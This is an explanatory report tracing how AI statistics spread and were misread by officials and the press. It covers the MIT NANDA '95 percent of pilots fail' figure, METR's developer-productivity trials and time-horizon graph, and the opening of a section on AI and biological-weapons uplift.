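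The figure reached the British government within two weeks. On 1 September 2025, during a House of Lords discussion of what the civil service had gained from AI, a member asked about training. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied that a report from MIT had found that "95% of companies got very little benefit and 5% got massively disproportionate benefit" (Hansard, *Civil Service*, 2025). He said one reason for the difference was that successful companies trained people properly and let AI disrupt existing ways of working.

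Vallance was more careful than the headlines. He spoke of companies instead of pilots, and of "very little benefit" instead of "zero return". But the report hardly supports his point about training. It attributes the failures to a "learning gap", meaning mainly that the tools do not learn: they forget context, ignore feedback and repeat mistakes. Kahn had read the phrase as meaning that people did not know how to use the tools, and Vallance's answer fits that reading better than the report. His advice may still be good, and the report does stress fitting AI into existing work. Training civil servants is sensible whether the failure rate is 95 percent or 75, so the error probably did little harm.

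The 95 percent figure is only weakly linked to central banks, though the two are often mentioned together. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) warned that share prices looked stretched, and listed "disappointing AI capability/adoption progress" among the things that could bring them down. It does not mention the MIT report; news coverage made that connection. London Loves Tech, for example, followed its account of the warning with the 95 percent figure, so a reader could easily have assumed that the Bank relied on it.

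The figure may have had more influence on the general mood. *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025), a blog post from Cambridge's business school, named the study as perhaps the one event that set off that autumn's worries about a bubble. The bank HSBC, which disagreed that there was a bubble, called the 95 percent figure "the dubious figure that started it all". Commentators often cited the study alongside a July 2025 experiment in which AI slowed software developers, and the two seemed to confirm each other although they measured different things.

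### Early critics and a late correction

Specialists spotted the problem almost at once. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote on LinkedIn that he had read the report several times and could not find where the 95 percent came from. He pointed out that a tool could be "unsuccessful" by the report's definition without having zero return, and asked NANDA to release its data or retract the report. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich quoted Werbach at length and compared the claim to saying that 95 percent of drivers had failed when 80 percent of them had no car.

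Raynovich, a technology analyst, also made a weaker argument. His firm had collected more than 130 examples of companies that reported gains from AI, and he concluded that a 95 percent failure rate was impossible. But a list of successes cannot show how many other companies failed, as he partly admitted.

Both he and Kahn noticed that NANDA had an interest in the result. The report recommends agents that remember and learn as the remedy for failing tools, and it names NANDA as part of the infrastructure for such agents. Kahn added that there was no sign the researchers had skewed their data. Still, NANDA's interest is a good reason to want the interview counts published, and it makes the unexplained choice of the most pessimistic number harder to excuse.

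In January 2026 an essay traced the figure to its source and called it an "orphaned" statistic, one that people keep citing without knowing where it came from. The essay's author had sent questions to the two MIT researchers among the report's four authors but got no reply. Tod Machover, faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, did reply, and described the report as a preliminary piece that the researchers had posted briefly to invite feedback. Seeking feedback on a draft is reasonable, but his account fits poorly with the lead author's interview in Fortune, published the day the report appeared on MIT's website. MIT's media office had confirmed in December 2025 that the work was unpublished and had not been peer reviewed.

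MIT gave these answers by email to one writer. It issued a public statement about the laboratory paper but not about the 95 percent figure, and copies of the report with MIT's logo are still online elsewhere.

The most accessible correction was a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Wiblin (2026) recorded it in February, and 80,000 Hours released it on 28 April, eight months after Fortune's story. He went through the 60, 20 and 5 percent figures, the inflated sample and the authors' work on AI agents, and said that he too had called the research "the MIT study" and taken it seriously because of the name.

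His correction goes too far in places. Wiblin concludes that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit", but the chart counts organisations, not applications, and a productivity gain was enough to count as success. In the episode he says he is sure the authors believe in what they are building, but the podcast's description, *'95% of AI Pilots Fail'* (2026), accuses them of "torturing the results" and says that the error was no accident. Someone who read only the description would see an unproven accusation of deliberate deception.

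### Use of the figure since

Nobody seems to have counted how often people cited the figure before and after these corrections, so we can't say whether its use fell. The January essay reported that the figure was still turning up in speeches and board meetings five months after Werbach's post. In some places the claim survives in a vaguer form. The Information's *AI Agenda Live Recap*, a piece of partner content, refers to studies in which most pilots fail, adds that "some dispute the figure", and then gives advice about why pilots fail.

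That vaguer claim is easier to defend. In NANDA's chart, 15 of the 20 organisations that piloted a custom tool had not reported success, so "most" would be right even on the corrected arithmetic, if the tiny sample can be trusted.

### What companies gain from AI

Better surveys also find that many companies see no effect on profits, though far fewer than 95 percent. In McKinsey's 2025 global survey of 1,993 people, 61 percent reported that AI had made no difference to their organisation's overall earnings. This is not a failure rate either, because a tool that saves a large bank a million dollars a year in customer service is a success, but the saving would be too small to notice in the bank's total earnings.

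Wiblin argues that if chatbots make individual employees more productive, a competent company should be able to turn that into profit. The Lords debate shows why this may take a while, and why only some of the time saved would ever affect a company's accounts. A government trial had estimated that AI tools saved civil servants 26 minutes a day, but Viscount Camrose objected that saved time is not the same as productivity. Vallance agreed, and said research elsewhere suggested that about half of the time saved goes into people's core tasks, a quarter into other strategic and creative work, and a quarter into their well-being.

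Slow adoption is also easy to mistake for failure. Stephen Phipson told a UK Parliament committee that 2 percent of British manufacturers had fully implemented AI in their factories, 37 percent were running small pilots, 43 percent were experimenting and 18 percent had done nothing. A careless headline writer could turn this into "98 percent of manufacturers fail with AI" by counting anything short of full implementation as failure, the same mistake that produced the 95 percent claim.

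Stronger evidence comes from studies that compare similar work with and without AI. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a US Senate committee that randomised trials, natural experiments and large surveys now cover customer support, software, legal analysis and firm-wide results. An official who wants to know whether a particular use of AI pays would learn more from a trial of that use than from a single failure rate for all companies. The trial would need to be recent, because the models companies can buy at the end of 2026 are far stronger than those behind NANDA's figures.

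## The 2025 finding that AI slowed software developers

In July 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete their work when they were allowed to use AI. Commentators often cited this experiment alongside the 95 percent figure, but it was much better research. METR stated the limits of the result clearly, and by February 2026 it thought developers were probably faster with the newer tools. The 19 percent figure is therefore out of date, but METR had trouble measuring the new effect, and no equally rigorous estimate has replaced it.

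### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the contributors $150 an hour.

The developers listed jobs that their projects needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own hours, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

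Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or the number of changes. AI can push both up without anyone getting more done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing each task before the coin flip and measuring time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks in the AI group took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. This estimate adjusts for the fact that the AI group's tasks were slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts. Without the adjustment, the average times differed by 34 percent. Taking 19 percent longer means getting about 16 percent less done per hour, since 1 ÷ 1.19 is 0.84.

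The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and even after the slowdown they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent respectively. The developers misjudged the effect of AI rather than their work in general, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times.

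Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them. They could not tell whether developers who rely heavily on AI had been less willing to take part, a question that became much more important in the next trial.

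The researchers also warned readers not to generalise. They wrote that AI might well help people who are starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up even developers like those in the study.

### Fortune's story, twice

Press coverage kept much of this caution. In *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, Rogelberg (2026) told Fortune's readers that the sample was small and specialised and that the study captured the technology at one moment. But she wrongly reported that the developers averaged five years' experience, which was their time on one project (most had been programming for over a decade). She also described the AI tools as brand new to them, although 44 percent had used Cursor before and nearly all had used chatbots.

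The timing of the coverage is a bigger problem. Fortune first ran the story in July 2025 and republished a version on 5 January 2026, still calling the trial "a recent study" although METR had by then spent months testing newer tools. The January version also included the MIT report's claim that only 5 percent of AI deployments had succeeded.

### A second trial that developers avoided

METR began that trial in August 2025. It covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Some of the projects were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. By then, many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete a whole programming job. METR (2026) published the results in February.

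| Group | Developers | Hourly pay | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 47 | $50 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks the true speedup is probably larger than these estimates, because of the people and tasks that never entered the trial.

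Suppose Cara has four tasks that would each take her four hours by hand, or 16 hours in all. With AI, two of them still take four hours each, one takes three and one takes one, for a total of 12 hours, or 25 percent less. Cara doesn't submit the last task because the coin flip might require her to do it by hand. The other three take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, so the trial records a saving of only 8 percent.

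Another developer, Dan, also has four four-hour tasks and does each in two hours with AI, but he refuses to take part in the trial. Across all of Cara's and Dan's tasks, AI saves 12 of 32 hours, or 38 percent, but the trial still records 8 percent. Randomisation can't correct this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit.

METR found that more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

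Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once often did other work while they waited, so they struggled to say how many hours a task had taken. Those errors could make AI look either faster or slower than it was.

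METR cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection bias worse. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but some developers who turned down $50 might have accepted $150.

The argument for a downward bias also assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, but in the first trial they were wrong about its average effect. If they withhold tasks that only feel faster with AI, this will not bias the estimate much. Developers are unlikely to be that wrong about a job that takes two hours with AI instead of 20, but nobody timed the withheld tasks. METR also relied on conversations with participants, although its first trial had shown how unreliable developers' impressions can be. It concluded that a speedup was likely but acknowledged that its data were "only very weak evidence" of the size. It is now considering other designs, such as shorter and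 better-paid experiments or giving developers fixed tasks.

### One update, two opposite readings

On 26 February, the blog post *METR Redesigns AI Productivity Study* (2026) reported that selection bias had plagued the new data. Less than seven weeks later, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), on the same blog, said the update "confirms" that experienced developers are 19 percent slower with AI. The April post discusses selection bias but gives none of the new estimates, so its readers saw the 2025 figure presented as a 2026 finding. METR's own wording may also have confused people who checked the original. It reported "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time, but a hurried reader could mistake a negative speedup for a slowdown.

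Other people made the opposite mistake, posting that new METR research showed an 18 percent productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post from early April, warned readers about these posts. The claim repeats an estimate for ten people without its confidence interval or METR's warning. It also gets the arithmetic wrong, since 18 percent less time would mean about 22 percent more work per hour. The blog post itself exaggerates slightly when it says developers "won't work without" AI, although 57 of them had agreed to work without it on some of their tasks.

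These are small blogs with unknown readership. More people probably never heard of the update. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes the 2025 result as having been "all over the place", but its writer came across the February update only some time after it appeared.

Specialists have also been slow to pick up the February update. Two large 2026 studies of programmers' output, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang) and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues), cite the 19 percent slowdown in their reviews of earlier research without mentioning the update. Demirer and colleagues also misreport the 19 percent increase in time as a 19 percent drop in productivity, when the drop should be 16 percent, although they thank Becker and Rush in their acknowledgements.

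### Central bankers' speeches

It is unclear how far the 19 percent figure reached officials. One of the most detailed central bank speeches on AI and productivity, where it might be expected to appear, mentions neither the figure nor METR. Lane, a member of the ECB's executive board, gave the speech, *AI and the euro area economy* (2026), in Frankfurt on 23 March 2026, a month after METR's update. Reviewing the evidence, he called the early results "encouraging in some domains" and gave two examples: ChatGPT cut the time that professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent, and an AI assistant helped customer support agents resolve 15 percent more issues per hour.

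The customer support study was already popular. In November 2025, Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, cited it in a speech as part of the "strong evidence" that AI can raise productivity. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reprinted the speech.

By leaving out METR's result, Lane avoided presenting a superseded finding as current. But both studies he used as examples tested older AI systems than METR's first trial did, and he didn't give the studies' dates in the speech itself. The choice of studies matters because the ECB's staff use such results in their projections. Their scenarios assume that AI raises productivity by 40 percent in the tasks it affects, a figure Lane describes as an average of the recent literature.

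These two speeches, by Lane and Jefferson, say little about what legislators and ministries have heard.

### Surveys and code counts in 2026

METR next surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and reported the results in May (METR, 2026). It asked about speed and value separately, because a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building a dashboard that would once have taken a week but was never worth a week of work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

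There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents also thought that in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown, AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The survey and the trial involved different people and different questions, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But METR's staff, who know the trial best, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

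Another estimate, by METR researcher Kwa (2026), is based on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

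He and colleagues had much better data. They followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) they merged. Developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Only part of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically clear, though He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company also paid for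 unlimited AI use, so the gains at other firms would probably be smaller.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have cheated in the obvious way, by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But code review suffered, as the load on each reviewer doubled and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, but it is a coarse measure of quality.

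AI raised output by 44 percent in code that the company had started since 2022. In older code the gain was 12 percent and could have been zero. This difference fits METR's first trial well, because Becker and colleagues studied developers in projects that were ten years old on average and named the projects' maturity as one reason for the slowdown. The 2025 trial may therefore still be useful, despite its age, to an official who runs a department on decades-old software.

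### More code than software

Demirer and colleagues asked whether all this code becomes software that people use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

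Their explanation is that people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. Suppose a release takes 35 hours of coding and 65 hours of everything else. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 12.5 hours and the whole release takes 77.5 hours instead of 100. That allows 29 percent more releases in the same time. Faster coding could not raise the gain above 54 percent unless the other 65 hours shrank too.

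Demirer and colleagues then checked four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not risen in any marketplace. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need longer to find the good ones.

These studies are more recent than METR's first trial and cover far more people, but they are observational and count the kinds of output that Becker and colleagues deliberately avoided measuring. Their data also end around spring 2026, so they too describe older models than developers use now. A fair summary for a minister would be that AI slowed one group of experts in early 2025, that most developers probably now write code considerably faster with it, and that much less of the gain has reached the people who use software.

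## The graph of how long a task AI can complete

METR's trials with developers measured how much time AI saves people, but the organisation is better known for a graph of what AI can do on its own. The graph, first published in March 2025, showed that the length of software tasks leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, and a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR stands by the trend but has revised many of the individual numbers, and popular versions of the graph often overstate what METR claims.

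### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

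The researchers then timed skilled people doing the tasks, using more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. Where several people succeeded at a task, they took the geometric mean of the times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks they had no timings, so they used their own estimates.

Next, each model tried each task about eight times, with software that let it use tools, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Models pass less often as the human time gets longer. The researchers described this decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when human time is on a logarithmic scale:

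chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β is the slope, meaning how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the chance is 1 ÷ 2, whatever the slope. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

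horizon at success rate p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. On an eight-hour task, t ÷ h is 4, so the model has a 1 in 5 chance of success. It has an 80 percent chance when t ÷ h is 1 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or 0.25, so its 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes.

Real curves are often flatter than this, which makes the drop larger. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed to readers of the discussion site LessWrong.

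The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of nearly two hours. The horizon doubles every 207 days along the line through the points, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Common misreadings

The hours on the graph describe how hard a task is for a person, but many people take them to show how long a model can keep working. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026), a chapter of an online book, describes METR as measuring "how long AI systems could work on their own". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, rejects this reading. A model that succeeds at a task is typically several times faster than a person. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row also counts only as doing one-hour tasks.

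Others apply the graph to all work. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts had stretched a result about software to tasks in general, which the paper itself did not do. A January 2026 METR note on the measure's limitations, written by one of the paper's main authors, reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

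Even for software, the task lengths reflect how long a newcomer to the code would take. When METR had contractors fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. An "eight-hour" task could therefore take an experienced staff member about half an hour to an hour and a half.

The third mistake is to treat a 50 percent success rate as reliable. In *The Task Horizon*, Dror Poleg introduces his chart with the correct 50 percent figure, then says the chart shows the length of work AI "can complete reliably". But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Someone with a new two-hour task cannot tell which group it belongs to. METR adds in its note that some tasks are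 only worth automating if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time.

METR's staff have also tried to correct these readings in the press. Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review for a February 2026 article on the graph that people were "reading too much into" it. The journalist Derek Thompson quoted her at the start of his list of myths about the graph.

### Objections to the tasks and the timings

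Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and an automatic check. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the paper passed more than 30 percent of the messiest half of these tasks. It argues that this should have been the main result, because those tasks are the most realistic.

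Kwa and colleagues answer that success rose at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. That supports the trend, but Transformer is right about the level of performance. An employer in early 2025 would have learned more about what a model could do in an ordinary office from the 30 percent figure than from the headline time horizon.

Those models are long out of date, but the objection still applies to newer ones. The article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Hong published in November 2026, reported on six models that the research group Epoch AI had tried on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

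The human timings are another weak point. Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had about five years' experience on average, so they don't represent programmers in general. Only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR used only the successes to set task lengths. It says it left out the failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone works on a task for six hours without finishing, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours.

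*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the people METR timed were all too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time, and the data could not rule this out.

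### Wide ranges and revised numbers

The estimates are least certain for the best models, which are the ones officials most want to know about. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision released in January, expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The table gives 50 percent horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

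| Model | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | –57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

After METR added tasks, its estimates of how long a task AI can complete mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made recent progress look faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks alone can therefore change the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

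In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then tested how much other modelling choices matter, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut that model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent.

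When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though these results were better than its real ones. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. The same change nearly doubled the 80 percent horizon, to just over two hours.

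*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate. The interval is so wide because the best models rarely fail all of the longest tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Without harder tasks, there is little evidence of where its success rate would fall below half.

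### Why the trend could still be right

An error that affects every model by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Suppose real work is harder than METR's tasks, and every true horizon is a tenth of the measured one. A tenfold difference is about 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach any given task length about 23 months later than the graph suggests, which is a modest error for someone planning a decade ahead.

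This only works if the gap between the tests and real work stays the same size. The gap may be growing, because companies train models heavily on problems that a program can mark, and METR's tasks are of that kind. METR conceded in its January note that it is hard to build automatically marked tests that do not overestimate real-world performance. The messiness comparison does not settle this, since it covered a small set of tasks and only included models up to early 2025.

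Supporters also point to evidence from outside METR. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues that such a clear trend across very different tasks suggests the measure is tracking something real. *METR Time Horizons*, a post arguing that horizons now grow tenfold a year, calls them the best single benchmark available. It finds that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also became about twice as fast in early 2024. This makes it less likely that the speed-up comes from a quirk of METR's task set, though an index built from benchmarks may share the task set's bias towards work that is easy to mark.

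In a statistical re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps on the graph. Leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the graph's scale. The scale can't explain the later rise from one hour to about 12 hours.

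### Forecasts that extend the line

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend themselves and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. The paper's introduction gives a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031, but the range in its discussion section ends in mid-2030. Neither range accounts for a change in the trend or a difference between the tests and real work. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty comes from these two possibilities.

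In January 2026, Cotra used the trend to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she thought that forecast was much too low.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, went further and assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. A commenter in tdo's thread read its curve as reaching four hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025. METR's 80 percent figure for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was a little over an hour. According to METR's January note, changing only the assumed acceleration in a later forecasting model from the AI Futures group moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. METR has little data for choosing between those dates.

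*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of AI time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons on the *AI 2027* curve were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

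These ratios are a strong reason not to read the graph as a forecast of office work. They are weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because Naam derived the benchmark horizons by converting scores from Epoch's index. If the companies also timed tasks by how long their own staff take, the gap in speed between METR's contractors and experienced maintainers could explain much of the difference.

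### What happened to the error ranges

METR publishes an interval with each estimate, but people who repeat the estimate often leave the interval out. In the LessWrong thread, tdo compared GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, without any ranges. GPT-5's interval, from 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes, includes both other figures. METR says in its note that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

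Revisions have also been slow to spread, even at METR. In August 2026, an FAQ answer on its results page still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, seven months after METR had raised the estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, states that the original graph showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is close to the 131 days that METR later calculated for the period since 2023.

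Some writers do keep the caveats. Cotra reported the full interval for Opus 4.6 and told readers not to take the 12-hour estimate literally. But she works at METR, and her readers already follow AI closely.

### Models that have outgrown the tasks

By February 2026, even the expanded task set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The best models passed so many of the tasks that the set was of little use for comparing them. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In August, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. METR says it lacks the capacity to test every model, so a model's absence from the graph doesn't suggest that it is weak.

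METR has had to rely on other evidence for newer models. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgement mainly on one task, a race to train a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, the model's developer. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved it. The judgement is therefore weaker evidence than a result from a large set of tasks run the same way for every company's models.

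On 20 November 2026 METR released a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

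Models have improved even on work that is hard to check. METR rated test designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects that trends on such work will remain difficult to establish. Officials can reasonably cite the graph as evidence of fast progress on well-defined software tasks, but should not rely on an exact number of hours for any of the latest models.

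## Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

METR's graph shows what AI can do by itself, but for biological weapons, officials have mostly wanted to know whether a person with bad intentions would get further with AI than with a search engine. The evidence has changed direction several times since 2023. Early warnings suggested that AI would soon help a great deal, but two studies in 2024 found no clear effect. Test scores in 2025 renewed the concern, and then a large laboratory trial reported in 2026 again found no clear effect on its main measure. Governments and companies made rules and built safeguards throughout this period.

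### A classroom exercise and a Senate hearing

In June 2023, researchers described a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave information with both peaceful and harmful uses to students who had no scientific training. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the exercise had no control group. The exercise therefore could not show whether the students would have found the same information through an ordinary web search.

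On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making biological weapons involve knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He said his company had found that AI tools could already fill in some of these steps. He also forecast a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI would "fill in all the missing pieces", enabling many more people to carry out large attacks. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* reprints this forecast.

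Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described worry in both parties. The headline of TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) also mentioned human extinction. Only the line underneath reported that Amodei did not think AI could help build a bioweapon yet, and it wrongly called him a senator.

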